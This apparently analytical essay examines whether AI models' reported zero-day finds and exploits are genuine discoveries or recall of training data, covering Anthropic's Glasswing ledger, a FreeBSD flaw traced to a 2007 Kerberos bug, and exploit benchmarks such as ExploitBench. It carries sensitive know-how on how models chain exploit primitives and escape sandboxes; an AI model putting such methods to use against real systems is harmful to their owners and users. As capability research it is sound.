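Maintainers have rated the flaws as less severe than Claude has. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compares the two on published findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The two comparisons cover different sets of findings, so they don't strictly conflict. But maintainers are in a better position to know whether an attacker can reach the affected code, so I would give their ratings more weight in judging how dangerous these flaws are.

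The best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw depended on a missing check that was normally harmless, a faulty step the program normally never reached, and a comparison that went wrong only for extreme values. The model had to recognize that all three could occur together, a fact it could hardly have recalled from a description of any one of them.

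The model found the flaw in one of about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The agents focused on different files rather than all attempting the same problem, so the figures don't show how often the model would find this flaw if it tried again.

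The researchers also spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a heavily tested program for processing video. One flaw the model found had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, and fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it. It was not especially dangerous, and the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model did write exploits for other flaws, including one in the FreeBSD operating system that the flyingpenguin post attributes to retrieval.

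### FrontierCyber and later models

It is hard to compare models using bug hunts like these. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the results depend on which system the researchers choose, when they look, what tools they use and how lucky they are. Also, once somebody publishes a flaw, it is no longer a clean test for the next model.

Irregular built a fixed set of challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and devices. Each challenge has a goal that Irregular can verify, but no planted flaw and no prepared route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

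| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are only predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on Hard than on Medium, so a high score on Hard is not good evidence that a model found something especially obscure. A model can also solve some of the challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up, so the scores are not counts of discoveries.

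GPT-6 Astra did find several zero-days along the way. One was a memory flaw in a widely used database system. Another let a phone app with read-only access to text messages change or delete them. A third was in a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a complete attack would also have needed a flaw that escapes the sandbox. The company is withholding technical details while the makers work on fixes, so outsiders cannot yet judge how original the finds are.

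OpenAI has given Astra its "Critical" cybersecurity rating, which is for models that can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). In Irregular's tests, however, Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Evidence on later models suggests that capabilities are increasing. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a hardened simulated network with no planted route in, though this tested whole attacks rather than finding flaws alone.

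### Had anyone reported these flaws before?

Confirming that a flaw was unreported takes more than a crash in a sealed container. The maintainers have to confirm that they had received no private reports of it, and someone should also search public records of earlier fixes. A CVE helps by giving the flaw an entry that others can check. But maintainers sometimes release a fix without one, and two people can find the same flaw before either publishes it.

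Anthropic has reported flaws that others had already fixed. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity mentions one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a team called AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By September 2026, Garrity had counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report reached them. Anthropic has a long backlog, so the model may have found some of these flaws before they were patched. Judging whether a finding was new would require comparing the date of the patch with the date of the discovery.

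Different models probably often find the same flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of models and supporting software on a single program whose flaws were not public, and confirmed 265 flaws with separate causes. All but 14.3% of these were found by at least two models. If that holds for other programs, most of the flaws that one company's model finds could also be found by another company's model.

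Anthropic publishes an unusually detailed ledger of its findings. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it posts a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the written details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same fingerprint, so the company cannot change a finding without detection after posting its hash. The hash proves only that Anthropic had the finding by the time it posted the hash. Anthropic posts hashes in occasional batches, and the earlier dates in the ledger come from its own records.

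On 2 November 2026, the dashboard maintained by Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for all its Claude models:

| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms have examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
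| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them without the firms' review |
| Patched | 629 | Reported findings that maintainers have since fixed |

Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that were confirmed as real flaws. A finding counts as a true positive even if Anthropic later learns that somebody had already reported the flaw, so the rate doesn't measure how many of the flaws are new.

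Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is much more critical of the same record. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic and selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in important software. Of the 7,349 findings in the ledger, VulnCheck counted only 217 marked as fixed, compared with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. Garrity thinks the duplicates confirm an earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them.

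The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger do not seem to show that outsiders had found the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the agents often found the same bug twice without anyone noticing at first. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering how many were repeats. The repeats were a real failing for maintainers who had to read the same report again.

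The entries that do repeat other people's discoveries are harder to count. Based on the numbers so far, they appear to be a small minority. Anthropic withdraws some of them, but it also withdraws findings it retracts and entries whose details it has edited. Withdrawn entries of all kinds make up about 6% of the ledger. Other known flaws stay in the ledger with a note on their individual pages, and maintainers had yet to respond to about 1,450 reports.

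Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's count of fixes with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 are the findings labelled "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic knows of 629 that maintainers have patched. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and Cornelißen runs a small AI bug-hunting project that checks every find before reporting it, so neither critic is disinterested.

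VulnCheck's case is stronger for curl, a common tool for transferring data. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) links such problems to Anthropic's decision to send unverified reports to maintainers who ask for them. One project is a small sample, and some rejected reports may describe real bugs that don't affect security. Still, the contrast with 94.2% is a good reason not to treat the 37,966 candidates, or even all 5,087 reported findings, as established zero-days.

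The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a larger total of at least 129,000 flaws verified through Project Glasswing. Companies presumably found many of these by searching their own products. Those findings do not appear in Anthropic's ledger, so outsiders cannot check whether they were new.

### How novel are the flaws?

Nearly all the published flaws are new instances of known kinds. Anthropic assigns each one to a bug class, and about two-thirds of the 95 CVE records on its November list are memory errors. Stone found a similar share among the zero-days that attackers used in 2021. Most of the other flaws on Anthropic's list are also familiar, such as web forms that pass an attacker's commands to a database, or login checks that an attacker can skip. Only one record has the class "other", and its title describes a stack buffer overflow, which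 attackers were already exploiting in the 1980s.

Even flaws that look unrelated can involve the same sort of mistake. Models from different companies found the SQLite and FFmpeg flaws about a year and a half apart. In both programs, the programmers had set aside a number as a marker, and another part of the code did not distinguish the marker from an ordinary value. Someone who knew about one flaw would not automatically find the other, but could look for it.

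The OpenBSD flaw is a better candidate for a new combination. Programmers have known about each of its ingredients for decades, but nobody had described how they fitted together in this code. As with Heelan's exploits, though, that is true by definition. A stronger argument is that reviewers of a security-focused operating system missed the flaw for 27 years, so seeing the connection was probably not routine. This argument would be stronger if we knew that many of them had looked closely at those lines.

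None of the flaws described here is a new class, and Anthropic's list contains no obvious candidate. But these searches were not well suited to finding one. An agent that looks for crashes in one file will mostly find the kinds of flaw that crash programs, which already have names. In the ticket-barrier example, the new fault lay between two barriers that both worked correctly, so an inspector who tested one barrier at a time would have missed it. Labels could also hide a new class, since anyone sorting thousands of bugs into a standard list is likely to put an odd one under the nearest familiar heading. Anthropic has not yet published the details of most of its findings. New classes are also so rare among the flaws people find that the few hundred published so far would probably not include one, no matter who had found them.

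## Does finding an unreported flaw rule out memory?

A familiar kind of flaw can still be a real discovery if the model did not remember it. Carlini and colleagues think that zero-days settle this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knew about the flaw before the model found it.
2. So no document described it.
3. So the training data did not describe it either.
4. So the model cannot have remembered it, and the discovery is genuine.

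Step 2 fails if someone had written about the flaw without telling the maintainers. Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth depends on an unstated premise that the training data contained no near-copy of the flaw either. Programmers often reuse one another's code. If two programs share the same faulty lines and someone has publicly described the flaw in one, a model might recognise it in the other, where it would still be a zero-day.

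Suppose two railways build their ticket barriers from the same drawings. In 2007, one announces that its gates close too slowly, and repairs them. The other installs its barriers a year later from the old drawings. An inspector who reports the second railway's slow gates in 2026 is telling that railway something new. But the inspector may have timed the gates, or may have read the first railway's announcement and guessed that the second railway's gates had the same flaw.

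### The 2007 flaw in Kerberos

The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic publicised, CVE-2026-4747, has a similar history. Mythos Preview found it in code that checks signatures on requests to FreeBSD's network file server. The code copies part of each incoming message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits, so an overlong message overwrites the memory that follows. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2026-4747 Detail*, classes the flaw as a stack-based buffer overflow.

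Rival Security matched the flaw Mythos found to CVE-2007-3999, a flaw in MIT's version of Kerberos, a system that lets people and computers prove their identity over a network. Tesio (2026) quoted Rival's post to an Italian mailing list in May 2026, in *Mythos 'Discovered' a CVE Already in Its Training Data*. The flyingpenguin post gives the same history.

Public records confirm that the two pieces of code are related. The header of FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, the file with the flaw, credits the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song, and lists its source as revision 1.27 of an older file. MIT's file has the same credits and comes from revision 1.28.

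The FreeBSD flaw also matches the Kerberos flaw. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2007-3999* (2007), describes a stack-based buffer overflow in the MIT function that does the same job as FreeBSD's. Zero Day Initiative's *Multiple Kerberos Implementations Authentication Context Stack Overflow Vulnerability* (2007) prints the faulty line, which appears character for character in the FreeBSD code.

| Date | Event |
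|---|---|
| January 2002 | Revision 1.27 of the Michigan file, the source of FreeBSD's version |
| October 2002 | Revision 1.28, the source of MIT's version |
| 20 July 2007 | MIT receives a report of the Kerberos flaw, found by Tenable Network Security |
| 4 September 2007 | The Kerberos flaw becomes public |
| 3 November 2008 | FreeBSD's kernel gains the related code, without the repair |
| 19 March 2026 | Anthropic reports the flaw to FreeBSD |
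| 26 March 2026 | FreeBSD publishes its advisory |

The 2008 date comes from FreeBSD's change history, which shows that the developer Doug Rabson added the code 14 months after the Kerberos flaw became public. A warning about this exact mistake was therefore available before FreeBSD's kernel contained it.

Rival also argues that the 2007 and 2026 patches are "nearly identical", and they are certainly similar. FreeBSD's *svc_auth_gss.c*, a copy of MIT's repaired file, rejects a message that is too long for the space, and the check that Johnston (2026) added to FreeBSD's *rpcsec_gss* code does the same. But Mark Johnston, a FreeBSD developer, wrote the 2026 patch, so the resemblance is not evidence about what the model remembered. Nor is it good evidence that he had seen the old patch, since adding a length check is the obvious fix when one is missing.

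Anthropic's report to FreeBSD, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, suggested a different repair, making the space bigger. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the model was reproducing the 2007 patch, since Carlini wrote the accompanying message personally and may have chosen the repair.

### How the model might have found it

Flyingpenguin's "just retrieval," taken literally, cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2007 documents are about Kerberos. Even a model that had memorized them perfectly would have had to connect them to FreeBSD's code, identify that this code lacked the fix, and rule out that another part of FreeBSD rejected the long message first.

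More plausibly, the model transferred what it knew about the Kerberos flaw to related code that hadn't been patched. Human auditors do this deliberately in variant analysis. They work out the mistake behind a repaired flaw, then check whether code with the same origin has been fixed too. Much of the skill is knowing what related code exists and describing the mistake broadly enough to recognise it when the names and layout have changed.

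People had already done some variant analysis for the Kerberos flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists repairs both to Kerberos and to a separate library called librpcsecgss, so somebody had recognised at least one related flaw. FreeBSD's kernel did not yet contain the code, and apparently nobody repeated the check when the code was added. Anthropic's report also included a little variant analysis, which identified the same mistake in a second copy of the code, in a FreeBSD library outside the kernel. Johnston repaired both copies.

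Rival's text fits this reading better than its headline does. The headline puts "Discovered" in quotation marks, but the post calls the find "an instance of combinatorial creativity". Rival thereby concedes that the system did more than retrieve documents, because retrieval alone doesn't combine anything.

The model could also have found the flaw without using the Kerberos case at all. FreeBSD's code contains all the relevant facts: how much space the function sets aside, how long a message can be, and that nothing checks whether the message fits. Any programmer who has learned about buffer overflows knows to compare the message's length with the space available. In reply to Tesio, another member of the mailing list said that good programmers have had automatic methods of finding possible buffer overflows for decades. On this reading, the model used a general procedure learned from thousands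 of other examples, much as the models in Ruis and colleagues' experiment calculated slopes.

The critics overlook another possibility, that the model may have been able to read the repaired code during the test. FreeBSD's source tree now includes MIT's version of Kerberos, with the 2007 repair, and FreeBSD's log records a switch to MIT's version of a related library in August 2025. The model could read the source code of the program under test, so if its copy of FreeBSD was recent enough, it could have found both functions and found that only one of them checked the length. The model would then have made the comparison itself, but with help from a file in its container rather than from its training data. Anthropic's report says that the exploit worked on version 14.4, but not which version's source code the model read.

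### What would tell these apart

A transcript of the run would show which files the model opened, in what order, and what it wrote before it settled on this function. If the model mentioned the Kerberos flaw before checking FreeBSD, that would be strong evidence of transfer. If it opened the repaired file, that would suggest it compared code within the source tree.

A transcript that mentioned neither would be harder to interpret, because a model can be influenced by something it learned in training without writing down the source, just as a programmer may find a line suspicious without remembering why. Anthropic's public entry for the flaw includes the report and a timeline but no transcript.

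Carlini's message to FreeBSD offers weak evidence about whether Carlini knew of the 2007 flaw. Carlini was nearly certain that the reported flaw was real but uneasy, because "this feels like something that would have been caught". Someone who knew about the 2007 flaw could readily have explained how such a simple mistake had survived. Carlini probably didn't know about it, in which case nobody steered the model towards it, and the model's output probably didn't mention it either.

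Researchers could test this more cleanly by training the same model twice, once with the 2007 material and once without, and running both versions on FreeBSD many times. If both found the flaw equally often, the model did not need the Kerberos case. If the version trained without it found the flaw much less often, transfer would be the better explanation. Besides the advisories, researchers would have to find and remove the copies of the repaired code that many operating systems include, because the repaired code shows what the unrepaired code lacks.

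Training a frontier model twice to study one flaw is impractical for almost everyone, but a much smaller model might be enough. According to flyingpenguin, the security company AISLE showed the flaw to eight models whose weights anyone can download, and all eight detected it. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. An experiment on models of that size would be far cheaper, but the result might not carry over to Mythos Preview, because a large model may remember obscure patches that a small one does not.

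Researchers could also run two tests that require no retraining. They could rename everything in the FreeBSD function and rearrange it so that it did the same thing but no longer looked like MIT's code. A model that depended on the resemblance should do worse. They could also show a model the repaired function. If the model still reported the flaw, it would be relying on something other than the code in front of it, perhaps a memory of the original flaw or a tendency to flag code that copies messages.

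### Two public models and the same file

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tests whether the discovery required Mythos Preview. Vidoc, which sells tools for finding flaws, gave five of Anthropic's published cases to two publicly available models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It ran the models in opencode, an open-source coding agent.

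The prompts named the file to examine. The model being tested then divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece. For FreeBSD there were 42 pieces, and the flaw was in the thirtieth. The prompt for that piece named the function and the range of lines, but Vidoc explains that those instructions came from the model's own plan. The agents could open other files in the source tree to check their suspicions.

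| Program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 attempts | Found in 3 of 3 attempts |
| Botan (an encryption library) | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Partial results in 3 attempts | Partial results in 3 attempts |
| wolfSSL (an encryption library) | Partial results in 3 attempts | Partial results in 3 attempts |

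Partial results could fall short of identifying the flaw. In the closest attempt on wolfSSL, the model noticed a missing check in the right place but was wrong about which check was missing and why it mattered.

These results are good evidence that the FreeBSD flaw is fairly easy to see once someone is looking at the right file, but they don't show how hard it was to find in the first place. Mythos Preview went through hundreds of files over several hours, while Vidoc started with the one already known to be faulty. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms the other 41 agents raised, which an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to sort through.

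Three attempts per model is also a small sample. A model that succeeds 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and one that succeeds 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. So the difference between GPT-5.4's results on FreeBSD and OpenBSD is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The experiment says much less about provenance, because both models had very probably learned from the same public record as Mythos Preview, including the 2007 material. If all of them remembered the Kerberos flaw, they could all have transferred it to FreeBSD. If none of them did, they could all have read the code and seen the problem. (They had presumably not learned of the FreeBSD flaw itself, at least in the case of Opus 4.6, which was in use weeks before FreeBSD's advisory. But Vidoc does not mention cutting the agents off from the internet, where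 the answer was by then easy to find.)

A success is evidence of memory only if a model without the memory would have been likely to fail. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(finds the flaw | remembers the Kerberos case) / P(finds the flaw | does not remember it)

Suppose a model that remembers the Kerberos case always finds the FreeBSD flaw. If a model without that memory would find it 95% of the time, one success gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, in favor of memory. Three successes raise it only to about 1.17, which is still almost no evidence either way. If the model without the memory would find the flaw 10% of the time, one success gives a ratio of 10 and three give 1,000. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Vidoc's experiment could not measure them because it included no model known to lack memory of the Kerberos case.

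Both models found the Botan flaw, which involved mistaken trust in a certificate, every time. This suggests that a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean a model is relying on memory. If the flaw doesn't closely match any documented one, models can find some flaws reliably without a documented match. But no one seems to have searched for a match as thoroughly as critics did for the FreeBSD flaw.

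In a post, flyingpenguin argues both that the FreeBSD discovery was retrieval and that cheap models can detect the flaw. Both could be true, but the second claim weakens the case for the first, because the easier it is to see the flaw by reading the code, the less reason there is to think that Mythos Preview needed memory to find it. A small model also has less capacity to memorise obscure patches from 2007, so AISLE's result, if anything, favours independent discovery.

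### Replies to the critics

Anthropic does not appear to have directly answered the comparison with Kerberos. The closest to a reply are two emails that Carlini sent to flyingpenguin's author on 21 April 2026. According to the post's summary of them, Carlini confirmed that the model was Mythos Preview and explained that the set-up was originally for Linux. Carlini replaced Linux with FreeBSD and started the experiment, and the model found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. The 2007 flaw does not appear in the summary.

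The emails do answer a different criticism, flyingpenguin's objection that a person pointed the model at the faulty part of FreeBSD. According to Carlini, the person chose only the operating system.

Carlini also told flyingpenguin that Anthropic had presented FreeBSD mainly as an example of exploitation, and that the impressive part was the exploit the model wrote. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, likewise say that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. This is a reasonable account of why the case mattered to Anthropic, but it does not affect the argument from zero-days, which is about finding flaws and which Carlini and colleagues make in general terms.

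One better reply is that the model's conclusion had apparently not been written down anywhere. The 2007 documents show that Kerberos had the flaw, but they could not have reported it in FreeBSD's kernel, which did not yet contain the code. If anyone had published the connection later, FreeBSD's developers would probably have heard about it and fixed the code. Yet FreeBSD (2026) listed every supported version as affected, more than 17 years after the code was added. An attacker may have known about the flaw and kept it secret, but then it would be unlikely to have reached the training data.

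The critics also haven't shown that the model recalled the older flaw, only that it could have. The training data very likely included the 2007 patch, since Kerberos is so widely distributed, but a document can be in the training data without influencing a particular answer, as Ruis and colleagues' results for simple sums suggest. To support the word "retrieval", the critics would need output showing that the model drew on the Kerberos case, or an experiment showing that removing the case from the training data changed the result. flyingpenguin and the quoted parts of Rival's post offer neither.

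Anthropic has no such evidence either. It tried to choose flaws that the model could not have remembered, which would have made the evidence unnecessary. That doesn't work for FreeBSD, because a near-copy existed, so anyone who makes a claim about how the model found that flaw has to show it. Carlini and colleagues may not disagree much. In their conclusion, they credit language models' success partly to an "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", which is a fair description of what variant analysis requires.

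### What a zero-day proves

The FreeBSD flaw passes the weakest test of absence, because probably no document in the training data described it, but it fails the stronger test, because the data contained the same idea in other words, including the faulty line. It also falls within routine variation, since a competent auditor who knew the Kerberos flaw and the code's history could have found it by checking whether FreeBSD had the fix.

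This will not be unusual, since many of the zero-days in Stone's reviews were close relatives of earlier flaws, and there may be other relationships that nobody noticed. Other discoveries, such as the OpenBSD flaw, are harder to explain as variants of earlier flaws. The argument from zero-days is therefore stronger for some flaws than for others, and anyone relying on it has to check whether the particular flaw has known relatives.

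On its own, a zero-day can prove only that the model did not copy a published answer. As far as anyone knows, no one had published the fact that FreeBSD's kernel contained this mistake as of March 2026. But the kind of mistake, the faulty line, the repair and the shared origin of the two files had all been public for more than 17 years.

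## Are models' exploits built from known techniques?

Models' exploits are mostly built from known techniques, and Anthropic's researchers agree. A single flaw rarely gives an attacker control of a computer. The attacker first has to turn it into a more useful ability, such as reading memory that should be off limits, then use that to gain stronger abilities, getting past mitigations along the way. Security researchers call these intermediate abilities primitives. In their conclusion, Carlini and colleagues describe exploit writing as "a mostly mechanical process" of chaining together well-understood primitives.

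One technique they mention is return-oriented programming, in the research literature since 2007, which takes over a program by running short pieces of its own code in a different order. They claim novelty only for the flaws Mythos Preview found and the ways it chained them, and add that most people who write exploits don't invent techniques either.

Outsiders could check little of the claim about chaining, because most of the flaws had no patch yet and Anthropic withheld the details. It could discuss only the simplest exploits. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD exploit, which gives an attacker complete control of a server over the network, "rather standard" apart from some trouble fitting it into the available space. The withheld exploits include one for a web browser that joined four flaws and nearly a dozen for Linux that each joined two to four. But the number of flaws in a chain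 is weak evidence of novelty, and Carlini and colleagues did not report searching for earlier exploits that joined the parts in the same way.

People also contributed to some of the most serious attacks. For several browsers, the model found the flaws and built the first stage by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe.

### Published walkthroughs

Carlini and colleagues also tested the model on 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025 that were already public. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Each exploit gave an ordinary user administrator access to the machine.

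Publicly known flaws often have published exploits. The clearest evidence of recall in Anthropic's account is that the model occasionally referred to published walkthroughs, for instance when it worked on a flaw called CVE-2024-1086. These references give only a lower bound on how often it relied on recall, since a model can use a walkthrough without mentioning it.

The researchers doubt that recall explains the two Linux exploits they describe in detail. They say the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for flaws nobody had reported, so it had no walkthrough to recall. If so, the model did not need a walkthrough to work at that level, although it may still have used one in these two cases. Readers could not check the comparison because Anthropic was withholding the other exploits.

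Neither of the two exploits clearly contains a new technique. Carlini and colleagues describe one important step in the second exploit as standard. Later in that exploit, the model faced a mitigation that stops programs from copying protected parts of memory, and it got what it needed from areas the mitigation doesn't cover. That took ingenuity, but it did not break the mitigation.

Knowing the techniques is not enough to write exploits like these. In another test, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws in Firefox, with the browser's sandbox switched off, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test. Both models had presumably learned about the same famous techniques, so the difference in results probably came mostly from how well they could apply them. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos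 Preview to write exploits and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

### Forty exploits for one new flaw

In January 2026, Heelan published an experiment in which agents had no published walkthrough to draw on. It used a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 had found the flaw, and nobody had published an exploit for it. Heelan asked agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different goals, mitigations and restrictions on the exploit. The goals included opening a command line and writing a file.

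The agents read the source code, ran QuickJS in a debugger and kept trying. They produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, in most cases within an hour. A run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30 if it used its whole budget.

The exploits all went through gaps that exploit developers already knew about, and none broke a mitigation in general. In the earlier example, the mitigation was the ticket barrier's buzzer. Suppose it is well known that the buzzer misses people who keep close to the left-hand wall. Walking along the wall would exploit that known gap, whereas a general break would silence any buzzer of that design. A general break would count as a new technique if nobody had described it before, but forty ways of reaching the wall would not.

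The best candidate for an exploit that goes beyond known techniques came from the hardest scenario. Heelan enabled a full set of modern mitigations, removed all of QuickJS's functions for handling files, and asked for an exploit that would write a specified string to a specified file. GPT-5.2 produced one in just over three hours by chaining seven calls to functions already in memory. The run cost about $50, or $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

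Heelan could not find GPT-5.2's solution written down but suspected that practitioners already knew it. Nobody seems to have pointed to an earlier description since. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because few people have a reason to look for one, and those most likely to know such a trick often keep their methods private.

QuickJS is also a fairly easy target. The JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and as complex. Small programs like QuickJS are closer to the puzzles in hacking competitions, whose players publish many solutions, so the agents may have had plenty of similar examples to learn from.

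### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a much harder target, V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw, even if the flaw is already public. The benchmark consists of 41 flaws that Google has fixed. For each one, the model gets the faulty version of V8, a short description and the patch, but no exploit. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action.

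Most tests of this kind record only success or failure. Lee and Brumley instead check for 16 separate abilities, grouped into five tiers. The lowest tier requires only that the model's input reach the faulty code, which nearly every model managed because the patch shows where that code is. The highest tier requires the model to run code of its choice. V8's sandbox, which confines an attacker to one region of memory, stays on throughout.

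The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of the nine models got that far in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Built primitives inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
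| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 did run its own code on one flaw when it worked inside OpenAI's coding tool instead of the researchers' software. A week after the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that the benchmark's public scoreboard showed two flaws for one model other than Mythos Preview, again only when it worked inside proprietary software. Their count for Mythos Preview is 21 flaws instead of 18 because it includes a second set of runs, in which the software sometimes prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. All these results date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

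The two accounts differ on who ran the tests. According to Lee and Brumley, Anthropic paid for the use of its models and had no part in the measurements. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and passed the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The difference probably matters little for the count of 18, because an automatic check decides each score. It matters more for claims about how the model reached its solutions, because Lee and Brumley have published transcripts only for models the public can use.

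### What the randomised checks rule out

The 41 flaws are public, and people have written about how to exploit them, so Lee and Brumley designed their checks to give no credit for copied values. The software runs each submitted exploit three times, changing the memory layout and the secret values each time, and the exploit passes only if it works in all three runs. The models submitted 429 attempts that contained a fixed memory address, either guessed or seen in an earlier run, and none received credit.

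This rules out the simplest kind of copying, in which a model reuses memorised addresses. But a well-written exploit works out the addresses it needs while it runs, so a model that remembered one could adapt it and pass. Similarly, changing a safe's code every night stops a thief who read the code in an old newspaper, but not one who read how to work it out by listening to the lock. Lee and Brumley say that they have not proved the absence of memorisation, only that their scoring doesn't reward it. Even the claim about scoring goes a little too far, since the scoring would reward a model for remembering a good method.

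The instructions to the models make the transcripts harder to interpret. Each model is told that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore anything it thinks it knows. This may stop a model from relying on half-remembered details, but it can't erase what the model learned. It may also make the model less likely to mention a walkthrough it does remember, so the absence of such mentions would be weaker evidence here than in Anthropic's tests.

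Lee and Brumley read transcripts and believe that the models drew on "technique-level recall", meaning that the models remembered typical patterns for a kind of flaw and typical ways to build primitives, much as a human researcher would. In the runs that reliably built primitives inside the sandbox, the model read the patch, worked out which assumption the flaw violated and built something to exploit it. Lee and Brumley did not see these runs copy a known exploit word for word.

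The number of turns Mythos Preview took also suggests that it was building its exploits rather than recalling them. When it succeeded, it usually finished between turn 110 and turn 200. A model that had memorized a complete exploit would presumably have submitted it much sooner, although adapting a memorized exploit to a particular version of V8 can also take a while.

The publicly available models did best on flaws in the part of V8 that runs WebAssembly, a compact code format. Lee and Brumley note that the path from such a flaw to a primitive is short and already documented. The models did worst on flaws in the compiler, which require reasoning about how several stages of optimisation interact. This is what we would expect if these weaker models relied on known techniques. But the WebAssembly flaws are also easier to reason about, which would produce the same pattern even if the models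 recalled no known technique.

Mythos Preview's 18 successes were less concentrated. Six involved WebAssembly flaws, three the compiler and related parts, and nine a group of older flaws. This makes it less likely that the model relied on a single well-documented technique, though it could still have used a different one for each kind of flaw.

### A route that two experts had rejected

The strongest case for novelty in ExploitBench is CVE-2023-6702. Its identifier dates from 2023, although the paper says all 41 flaws were reported in 2024 or later. The date matters a little because write-ups of an older flaw have had more time to enter training data.

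People had already exploited this flaw, but their exploits sometimes failed because they depended on luck. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, which is a large improvement for an attacker who may get only one attempt.

In a statement that Cheng and colleagues quote, Seunghyun Lee, ExploitBench's first author, recalls privately discussing exactly this plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw. They quickly dismissed it as too complex. Lee writes that the model "executed this cleanly and flawlessly", and did so "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

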